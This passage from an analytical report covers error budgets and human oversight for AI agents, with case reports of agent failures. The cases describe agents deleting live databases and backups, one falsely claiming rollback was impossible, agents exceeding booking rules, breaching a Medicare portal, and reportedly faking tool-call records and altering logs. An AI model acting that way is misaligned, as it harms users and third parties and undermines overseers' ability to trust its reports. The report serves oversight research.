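A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide that removing the change is the best remedy. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages that developers attach to their changes, so the study misses cases where someone rewrote the bad code without mentioning a revert. Other measures can give conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the same code from Devin could look better or worse than human code, depending on whether the researchers measured how much of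 it remained or how soon somebody modified it.

Some faults never lead to a revert because the code works. At Google, AI-written code had a lower revert rate than human-written code, but over the year compute use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written functions, and memory use grew about 8% more.

A revert rate can also fall because the total number of changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all changes. But the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the company had more reverts than before. An error budget that counts failures per month would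 show that increase, unlike one based on a percentage. The researchers treat the stable rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that it misses defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

#### Overrides and denials

In the first month of Cloudflare's AI code reviewer, engineers overrode it by forcing approval on 0.6% of 48,095 proposed changes, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). That is a lower limit on how often engineers disagreed with the reviewer, because complying with a mistaken objection is often easier than overriding it. The figure does not measure how often the reviewer approved bad changes, since those need no override.

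Counting the gate's blocks doesn't help much either. Gusto found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the gate is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, mistaken blocks alone would produce that figure if each session contained about 26 harmless actions. The gate could therefore have blocked something in 10% of sessions without stopping anything harmful. To interpret the figure, Gusto would have to check whether a sample of the denials were right.

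#### Incidents

Incidents are harder to overlook, but they are rare, so a short record contains little information. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. By the formula for clean records, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or three incidents in 500 changes. OpenAI says it tests its reviewer on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few of the dangerous situations it needs to measure.

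#### Looking for what was missed

Most other agent actions, such as sending an email, don't leave even these imperfect records. On the shared storage, the nearest equivalent is the number of requests to restore a file. That number would be zero for the first five weeks after the agent deleted the colleague's measurements, and the group might take this as a reason to relax the checks further.

A team can reduce the bias by looking for errors itself. For example, it could send a random 1% of the actions that would normally skip review to people who have time to examine them properly. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day, that would be 250 reviews a day. If the reviewers caught everything, 12 days without finding a fault would rule out a fault rate above 0.1%. Since they won't, the team should also plant some known faults in the sample. If reviewers find real faults in 0.4% of the changes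 and catch half of the planted ones, the true rate is probably nearer 0.8%, provided the real faults are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

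## Surveys and guidance: how teams decide what error rate to accept

A team that has estimated its agent's true error rate still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The most detailed evidence on how teams approach this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Its data come from April to November 2025, so they are more than a year old and predate changes such as Anthropic making its automatic gate the default.

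### How production teams limited errors

None of the 20 teams reported using a conventional reliability target, such as 99.999% availability. Most teams instead restricted what the agent could do and relied on people to catch its mistakes.

| Practice | Share | Answers behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People evaluate the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey responses |
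| The team has no set of test cases with known correct answers | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 95% intervals are about 56% to 79% for the first figure and 57% to 86% for the second. The real uncertainty is larger because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. The paper describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and about half also selected a language model as a judge. The figure therefore shows that human evaluation is common, but not that teams rely on it more than on other methods.

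Nearly half of the agents (47%) stopped for a person after four steps or fewer. Under the p^n model, an agent that gets 95% of steps right has an 81% chance of completing four steps without an error and a 60% chance of completing ten. Frequent stops therefore leave fewer errors to find at each review. But the survey question covered steps within one part of a task, so whole tasks may be longer.

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in online services and proposes repairs, which engineers then carry out. Three other teams kept their agents in a sandbox or simulation. With either restriction, a bad proposal can damage live systems only if someone acts on it or it passes a later check.

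About half of the surveyed agents (52%) served the organization's own employees. Interviewees said they had often chosen to start with internal users because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could correct them. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations tolerate higher error rates for internal agents, but they give no figure.

Some teams would struggle to measure their agent's error rate. A coding agent gets quick feedback from software tests, but the errors of an AI agent that handles insurance may show up only as financial losses or a patient's delayed approval. Test cases also take a long time to write. One team spent months writing about 40 and another six months bringing the total to roughly 100. Even if an agent passed all 100, its true failure rate could be almost 3%, by the formula for clean records. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most organizations can't afford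 thorough testing of multi-step agents.

Most respondents (61%) hadn't compared their agent with the software or people it might replace. Some said no meaningful comparison existed. Without a comparison, a team can't tell whether an agent that fails 2% of the time is better or worse than the alternative.

Seven of the 20 teams used a language model to judge live results. These teams accepted a result if the judge's confidence was above a set threshold and sent the rest to a person. People also checked a random sample of the accepted results, for example 5%, so that the team could estimate how many errors the threshold let through.

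### Surveys from 2026

Newer surveys suggest that many companies want to rely less on human review. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports a June 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees. Half said their company had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure visible to customers.

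According to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, two-thirds of the companies surveyed already let an agent change live code or systems based on automated tests alone, or were working to allow it within 12 months. Only 5% fully trusted those tests. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

The first figure counts companies that had at least one failure. It doesn't mean that half of agents fail, and it doesn't measure how often they do. A company with millions of runs will probably have at least one failure even if its agents are very reliable.

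Drawing on the same research, *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* reports that 23% of companies checked the quality of live answers in real time, while 51% monitored only system health, such as whether the agent was running. Health checks alone would miss a silent failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files and reporting success.

VentureBeat repeated the survey in July with 108 companies. Renascence, which summarizes the results, reports that 49% had experienced a customer-visible failure after passing tests, and that the share that trusted automated tests had risen from 5% in June to 13%. Those percentages correspond to about eight and 14 people, so the rise may reflect a change in who answered. Companies that had experienced a failure were also moving faster to remove human review. They may have learned little from the failure, or they may use agents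 more heavily, which would likely lead to both more failures and more automation.

*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a larger survey, of 2,527 decision-makers, by Sinch, which sells communications software. It found that 74% of companies had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after release. The share was 81% among companies with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice more problems or are more willing to act on them. In 16% of cases, companies withdrew the agent because nobody could work out what had gone wrong, which is a good argument for keeping detailed run records.

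Several surveys measure trust instead of errors. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by two companies that sell agent tools, in which 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. These answers show where leaders would use agents, but not what failure rate would change their minds. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, so there is little direct observation to compare the answers with.

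### Setting an error budget

Teams that run large websites have a more explicit method. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on reliability, explains how to set a service level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests that succeed. The error budget is 100% minus that target. With a target of 99.9%, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks can have 3,000 failures. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

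Google advises against a reliability target of 100%. Some components will fail, and each further improvement costs more and makes less difference to users, whose own connections also fail. Changes to a service are the main source of outages, so a team that allowed no failures could never improve it.

Suppose a university offers the storage-cleanup agent to all its research groups, which together use it for 5,000 runs every four weeks. A 98% success target allows 100 failed runs in that period. The university first has to define a failure, for example as any run that moves or deletes a file its owner wanted to keep in place.

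The university also has to decide in advance what to do when the budget runs out, and who will do it. Google's examples include giving priority to reliability problems and freezing changes to the service. A freeze isn't enough for an agent, which can make new mistakes in ordinary runs even if nobody changes it. The university would also need to tighten its oversight policy, perhaps by requiring the owner's approval for every deletion until failures return to an acceptable level.

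Google recommends that three groups approve the plan. Product managers agree that the target is good enough for users, developers agree to act when the error budget is used up, and the operations team agrees that it can meet the target without excessive work. If they can't agree to enforce the policy, they should revise the target or the way they measure it.

An agent whose failure rate is close to its target can exceed its error budget by chance. If the true failure rate is exactly 2% and failures are independent, the agent will exceed its budget of 100 failures in nearly half of all four-week periods. To stay within budget 95% of the time, it needs a true failure rate of about 1.7%. A team that ignores chance will often tighten its checks in response to random variation.

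#### Counting failures that nobody reports

A web server usually records its own failed requests, but the university's count, like a revert rate, would include only the failures that people notice. If the university counts 60 failures and people notice only half, the true number is 120, which already exceeds the budget.

Google suggests comparing the error count with complaints. In its example, the service received 40 support tickets on one day but used none of its error budget, a sign that the measure may be missing some problems. The university could likewise compare its error count with requests to restore files. Google also suggests feeding in data with known correct results, which resembles planting errors to test reviewers.

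### Separate budgets for repairable and permanent harm

A single budget treats every failed run as equally bad. The table shows two imaginary four-week periods for the university's agent.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that misplaced files, which someone later restored | 95 | 60 |
| Runs that permanently destroyed needed files | 0 | 3 |
| Total failures, out of 100 allowed | 95 | 63 |

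Judged by total failures, the second period is much better, but most researchers would prefer the first. The university could weight the failures with the cost formula from the theory section, but that would let it offset a permanent loss by preventing enough minor failures. If the formula assigned 10 units to a restored file and 999 to a permanent loss, avoiding 100 restorations would outweigh destroying somebody's measurements.

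Separate budgets prevent that exchange. Google recommends different targets for different kinds of request, since a billing request matters more than a check for notifications. The university could likewise allow 100 repairable failures per 5,000 runs, but only one permanent loss per 10,000. If the agent used up the first budget, the university would add checks and fix the agent. A single permanent loss would use up the second, and the university would then stop the agent from deleting anything permanently until the university had found the cause.

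The university cannot easily monitor its limit on permanent harm by counting losses. If 5,000 runs cause none, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 10,000, six times the limit. The university would need roughly 30,000 clean runs, or 24 weeks of use, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. It should therefore also count near misses, such as files restored on the last day before the backup expired. More importantly, it should make permanent deletion difficult from the start.

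Some errors also move from one budget to the other. By the time the colleague notices in week six that the measurements are gone, the four-week period has ended with no failure recorded and the loss has become permanent. The university would have to keep revising past totals for at least as long as people usually take to notice errors.

### Finding the cheapest oversight that meets a target

An error budget sets a limit, but doesn't show which oversight policy would meet it. Chatrath and colleagues designed READY, published in September 2026, to answer that question for a particular agent and job. They tested it on clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The method has four steps:

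1. **Define success.** The team decides what counts as a correct result. In the main test, the agent's verdict had to match the reference answer, which was yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot determine".
2. **Set a target.** The team chooses the share of cases that the agent and its human reviewers together must get right. The main comparison used 76%.
3. **Find the cheapest policy.** The agent completes a set of cases and states its confidence in each answer. The team looks for the confidence threshold that meets the target with the least human review, accepting answers at or above it and sending the rest to a person.
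4. **Test that policy on held-out cases.** The team applies the same threshold to cases it didn't use to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound is at or above the target.

The first step, defining success, can be harder than it looks. In the browser-agent studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked. If a team changes its definition of success after seeing the results, the held-out test no longer gives a reliable error rate.

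For the third step, READY calculates the combined reliability as

reliability = (share accepted × agent's accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. Two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, but needed very different amounts of review:

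| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, on the first half of the cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Held-out cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Agent's accuracy on the cases it kept | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The accuracy on the cases each agent kept can be calculated from the other published figures. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with overall accuracy, so a team can't infer it from a benchmark score.

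Both policies ended up well above 76%, so neither system necessarily needed that much review. They exceeded it partly because the researchers added a safety margin of five percentage points when choosing thresholds, and partly because some agents state only a few different confidence levels, so the team can't fine-tune the threshold. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen sent 62% of cases to a person, compared with 34% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was far stricter than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

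The held-out test still prevents some mistakes. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases for review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies chosen with the safety margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

#### What READY assumes about reviewers

Nobody reviewed the cases that the agents sent to a person. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right, so the qualification depends on an unmeasured number. The assumption also limits what any policy can achieve. For a target of 85%, the five-point margin raised the goal to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed accuracy, so every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person to meet it.

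Chatrath and colleagues calculated how accurate the reviewers would have to be for each policy to qualify. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would qualify.

Reviewers would probably be less than 90% accurate, because the agent sends them the cases it is least sure of, which may be difficult for people too. Fatigue and automation bias may lower their accuracy further. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on the held-out cases as on the first half, it was right on fewer than half of the cases it sent for review, so a reviewer who always agreed with it would fall far short of the required 67.7%.

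People can also be confident without being accurate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed silent defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. Clinicians working in their own field might do much better, but a team should measure their accuracy before relying on it. The team could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work and use the lower end of the measured accuracy in the formula.

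The clinical audit also avoids the problem of permanent harm, because the agent only reads records and a person can correct its verdict before anyone uses it. In the storage cleanup, a review after the agent had finished would be too late for deleted files without a backup. READY's general method allows approval during a run, but the team would have to run the agent again under each policy, because an intervention changes what the agent does next. The researchers haven't yet tested that on a large scale. They also didn't use READY's optional limit on severe failures, so a harmless wrong verdict counted the same as a dangerous one.

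### Guidance on stakes and reversibility

Published guidance mostly helps teams decide which actions need more oversight. Partnership on AI bases the decision on the stakes, the reversibility of the action, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do.

| Factor | Calls for stronger checks | Calls for lighter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Affecting someone's health or handling financial data | Scheduling or summarizing |
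| Reversibility | Paying, deleting or sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances | Choosing its own tools and keeping memory between sessions | Following a fixed workflow with preset tools |

The third factor is a useful addition to the usual stakes and reversibility. Two agents may both be able to delete a file, but one that chooses its own tools can delete it in ways nobody anticipated, so a check on one method may not be enough.

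AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, uses similar factors to sort actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, and medium-risk actions with a notification to an operator. A person must approve high-risk or irreversible actions. AWS also recommends automatic filtering before requests reach a person, and a fallback for when no reviewer is available, such as a second reviewer or a safe default.

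The two schemes do not handle minor but irreversible actions well. Partnership on AI classifies scheduling tasks as low-stakes and sending messages as irreversible, and sending a meeting invitation is both. Taken literally, AWS's rule would require a person to approve every invitation, which would use up the attention that reviewers need for payments and deletions. A more practical rule would require approval only when the permanent harm is above some limit.

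The notification tier helps only if the operator reads the message while the action can still be undone, and AWS gives no deadline for reading it. For the shared storage, a notification about a deletion would be much more useful if it went to the files' owner and included the backup's expiry date.

#### Does anyone give a number?

Neither Partnership on AI's summary nor AWS's page sets an acceptable error rate, and Singapore's official guidance, from IMDA, leaves the limit to each organization. Google's percentages are examples, and teams that use READY set their own targets. Meta's limits for RADAR are percentiles of predicted risk, which don't specify how many bad changes the company will accept.

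The acceptable error rate depends on the task. A 2% failure rate might be excellent for sorting old files but unacceptable for paying salaries. It would still be reasonable to expect each team to choose its own rate and explain it. Google recommends recording who proposed the target, who approved it, when they will review it, and whether it came from data or was a guess. That would at least let people outside the team see what error rate it has accepted and challenge it.

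### Who bears the errors a team accepts

An error budget, like a gate's threshold, may be set by people who don't suffer from the errors. Google's three groups all work for the organization that runs the service, and the product manager represents the users. That works reasonably well for a website, where dissatisfied users can complain or leave. But the colleague who loses measurements in the storage cleanup may never have used the agent, so a user satisfaction survey would not include them.

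The production survey includes a similar case, in which a mistake by an insurer's AI agent may lose the insurer money and also delay a patient's treatment. The insurer chose the agent and benefits from the labor it saves, but the patient had no say in what error rate was acceptable. Only 3% of the survey's respondents named governance as their main challenge, while 38% named technical problems such as reliability.

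An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose one laboratory at the university makes 200 of the 5,000 requests, and the agent fails on 40 of them because the laboratory names its files in an unusual way. The agent also fails on 50 of the other 4,800 requests. The 90 failures are within the budget of 100, but the laboratory's failure rate is 20%, while everyone else's is about 1%. Google suggests tracking how many individual customers receive the promised level of service, though it warns that the figures vary widely for customers who make few requests.

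The university could group its failure reports by who owns the affected files instead of by who made the request. It could also let those owners help set the budget for permanent harm and exclude folders they can't risk losing. A laboratory might accept a few misplaced files a month in return for more storage, but still refuse to let the agent touch its raw data.

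## Case reports: errors that were hidden, permanent or both

The university's two budgets depend on people noticing the agent's errors and learning which ones are permanent. Six published cases from 2025 and 2026 show how that can go wrong. In the table, detection counts as failed if the people affected found out only weeks later, and reversal counts as failed if an attempt to undo the effect didn't work or nothing could undo it.

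| Case | What the agent did | When people noticed | What they could restore | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | In time to restore it | The database | Neither, though the agent said that restoring was impossible |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted a live course platform and its backups | Within an hour | The database, after 24 hours | Neither, because the cloud provider still had a copy |
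| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | Within 10 minutes | Apparently all the data, after two days | Neither, because the cloud provider could recover the data |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Overwrote all but one of a user's files | In the same session | Nothing | Reversal |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | Took another customer off a waiting list | Not reported | The agent could not reverse it | Reversal |
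| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Read non-public files | After up to 54 days at OpenAI and 84 at the Australian agency | Nobody can undo the reading | Both |

None of the six cases involves an error that people found late and then fully repaired. Such errors must happen, but a colleague who notices in week three that a file is gone and restores it from a backup has little reason to publish a report about it.

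### Three deleted databases

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for entrepreneurs, during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing. Apparently no separate program enforced the freeze. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

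Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a company spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer and that Replit now makes it search the documentation first. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

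In the cost formula from the theory section, u is the probability that an undo works, and an undo works only if somebody tries it. If an agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible and half of all users believed it, u would fall by half, however good the backups were.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives an unusually full timeline of the second case. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". The error developed in stages:

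1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He then copied an archive from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live DataTalks.Club course platform.
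4. The agent stopped deleting duplicates individually and proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. It described this as cleaner and simpler, and Grigorev let it continue.

The command deleted two and a half years of students' coursework, the servers and network around the database, and the automatic backups. Grigorev discovered this when he found the site down, and contacted AWS around midnight, about an hour after the deletion. AWS found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He writes that without it, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

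Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. But Grigorev caught that mistake at the second stage, when it had produced only duplicates. The deletion also required a state-file swap that he didn't notice and a command that doesn't name what it will delete. A gate that compared "terraform destroy" with a request to delete duplicates could easily have allowed the command. A dry run would have listed the course database for deletion, which Grigorev would have been much less likely to approve. He now reads every dry-run plan and runs the commands himself.

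PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026 when an AI agent deleted it with a single request. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system, but its access token also worked on the live one, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data, and its programming interface did not require confirmation.

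Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, so the company had to rebuild bookings by hand from payment records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data after two days, apparently in full.

Railway already had an undo for this kind of deletion. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that when a person deletes a project or volume in the dashboard, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing anything. The agent's request bypassed that delay, so a deletion that a person could have cancelled with a click looked permanent to PocketOS. Railway has since extended the delay to more kinds of deletion. Before giving an agent access, a team should test the undo through the interface the agent will use, since the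 one people use may behave differently.

### Backups and logs beyond the agent's reach

In both 2026 deletions, the command that destroyed the data also destroyed the customer's most recent backups. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live database in one run out of 1,000, and an unrelated fault ruins the backup one time in 100. The team then loses both in one run out of 100,000. If the agent's command also deletes the backup, the team loses both in one run out of 1,000, which is as often as it would lose everything with no backup.

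The remedy is to keep backups under an account that the agent can't use. Grigorev added copies that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He also switched on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, but he acknowledges that a command can switch it off. An agent with his full permissions could therefore run that command.

Grigorev had also never fully tested whether his backups would restore. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table, and keeps the copy on standby until the next night. This tests the restore procedure well but is a weak check on the data, because a database missing half its rows would still return a count. Comparing the count with the previous night's would reveal a mass deletion. The program replaces the standby copy every night, so an error that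 goes unnoticed for three days will already be in it, and the team still needs older backups.

The research group's shared storage has a similar weakness if the agent's account can access the nightly backups. Backups are large and old, so an agent told to free up space could mistake them for files the user wants deleted.

Logs need the same protection. In a letter to OpenAI, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that investigators had found agents faking records of tool calls and trying to alter logs. A service outside the agent's control should therefore write the log. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends append-only logs, in which corrections are added as new entries and the old entries stay.

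For critical jobs, such as disabling dormant accounts, a consultant quoted by IT Brew suggests having a fixed script make the change instead of the agent. The script can use restricted credentials, record what it changed and save an "undo file" with the original state. This prevents the agent from improvising at the most dangerous point, but the script still needs the right list of accounts.

### A check that could not reveal the error

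Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, according to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. It then moved the files one at a time, which reportedly overwrote all but one of them. The likely reason is that, with no folder to move into, the computer gave each file the folder's name, so each new file replaced the last.

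By Vanlightly's account, the agent checked its work by listing the original folder, found it empty and declared that stage complete. But the original folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or disappeared, so this check could not have exposed the error, whereas listing the destination would have. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder made the same kind of mistake.

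Slashdot recounts that Gupta noticed the problem when he couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. The agent searched for the files, reported that they were gone and failed to recover them. Noticing the problem within the session didn't help because the files hadn't been backed up before the moves. The files were only experiments, so the loss was small, but the same commands would also have destroyed the colleague's measurements.

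Vanlightly concludes that an agent that is wrong about the state of the files should not try to repair them, since it may do more damage, and that recovery should depend on systems outside the agent. The Replit case supports this, because the rollback system worked even though the agent's account of it was wrong. But the argument applies mainly to repairs that an agent improvises from memory. An agent can reasonably start a recovery if a separate program restores the files, as in AgentRewind, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

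### Bookings and purchases

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The user hadn't approved the changes. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The gym's software evidently failed to enforce the limit on early booking.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, responded by recommending that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (ASD, 2026). Booking a gym class would seem to qualify. The risk was hard to see from the request because the harm fell on another customer, who may not have known why their place had disappeared. ASD's other recommendation, that a person should review actions that may affect other users, fits this case much better, but it would work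 only if the approval prompt mentioned the other customer.

An unwanted purchase may be easier to notice, since the user sees the charge, but reversing it can require proof. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record is accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may also have relied on a general permission that the user granted weeks earlier.

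Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into explicit limits, which the user approves and the provider digitally signs. The retailer would check the limits before accepting payment, to prevent a purchase that breaks them. Every request would carry a shared reference number for the task, to help settle disputes over refunds. Both measures depend on the provider translating the request correctly, so Luitel would also keep the user's original words. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates some of these records but doesn't determine who bears the loss.

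### Three near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three actions by its employees' agents that its gate stopped before they ran, so there was no damage to notice or repair. The last column is an estimate of what recovery would have involved.

| What the agent tried to do | What recovery would have involved |
|---|---|
| Publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site, after an upload to an internal drive failed | Removing the report, though not from the memory of anyone who had read it |
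| Stop processes in about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete resources, ending training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | Restarting the jobs from their last saved state, if they had one, and losing the computation since then |
| Grant full administrative control of a cloud account, when the user had asked for read-only access to billing | Withdrawing the access, then finding out what anyone had done with it |

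Anthropic reports that in each case the agent either found a safer way or asked the user. By contrast, when the databases were deleted, the only check on the final command at DataTalks.Club was a user who believed the agent was removing duplicates, and at PocketOS the provider carried out the request without asking anyone.

Still, the company selected these three successes for the announcement of its new default. The announcement doesn't list harmful actions that the gate allowed in the same period, although the company's own March test showed that the gate misses some. Even without the gate, another control might have stopped the deletions. The first and third actions were also relatively easy to judge because the commands visibly conflicted with the requests. The requests called for an internal drive and read-only access, but the commands involved a public site and full control. A gate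 has much less evidence for judging "terraform destroy".

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The last date comes from Martin (2026), *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*.

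| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency finds the email in a daily check of its inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
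| 23 September | The prime minister announces it | 96 |

The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, according to the prime minister, but apparently nobody at the agency investigated. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It sent the email 29 days later, to an address for tip-offs from the public.

News of an error therefore has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI knew by August, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it didn't learn of the problem until September. During those weeks, anyone else could have used the same weakness.

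OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything. Later accounts disagree about how serious this was. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, describes access to non-public files, as the government does. Martin reports that the portal's archived code sent every visitor to a guest entrance with no login, and suggests that the files the agent supposedly wrote may have been ordinary chart images.

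The documents in parliament appeared after Martin's article and weaken its more innocent explanation. An open guest entrance would explain the missing password, but it would not obviously explain a test file or a vulnerability that the agency's own staff confirmed. The agent's run record could probably settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it when the article was published.

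The portal was offline by late September. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027. None of this can undo the fact that the files were read, so earlier notice would mainly have helped to close the weakness sooner.

### Errors missing from the public record

On 16 September, a week before the government's announcement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports from the previous six months. These are a selection, and OpenAI told Martin that it was giving priority to the most serious incidents and expected its review to take months. Outsiders have found other incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that newly published data showed OpenAI's agents had affected more websites than previously believed. The nonprofit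 lab Transluce separately linked the agents to attempts to break into an Australian health institute and a university library.

Such cases can't establish an error rate, because three deleted databases could come from a few thousand risky runs or from many millions. Public records of these cases can also disappear. Gupta has since deleted his original post about the Gemini case, so the record of it now consists of other people's accounts.

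The published cases also favor errors that are easy to notice, such as a deleted database that takes a website down within minutes. If an agent wrongly changes one figure in a spreadsheet, the error may never be reported. People noticed at least three of the six errors here within an hour, but a team that based its value of d on that share would be too optimistic, because the table includes only errors that somebody eventually found.
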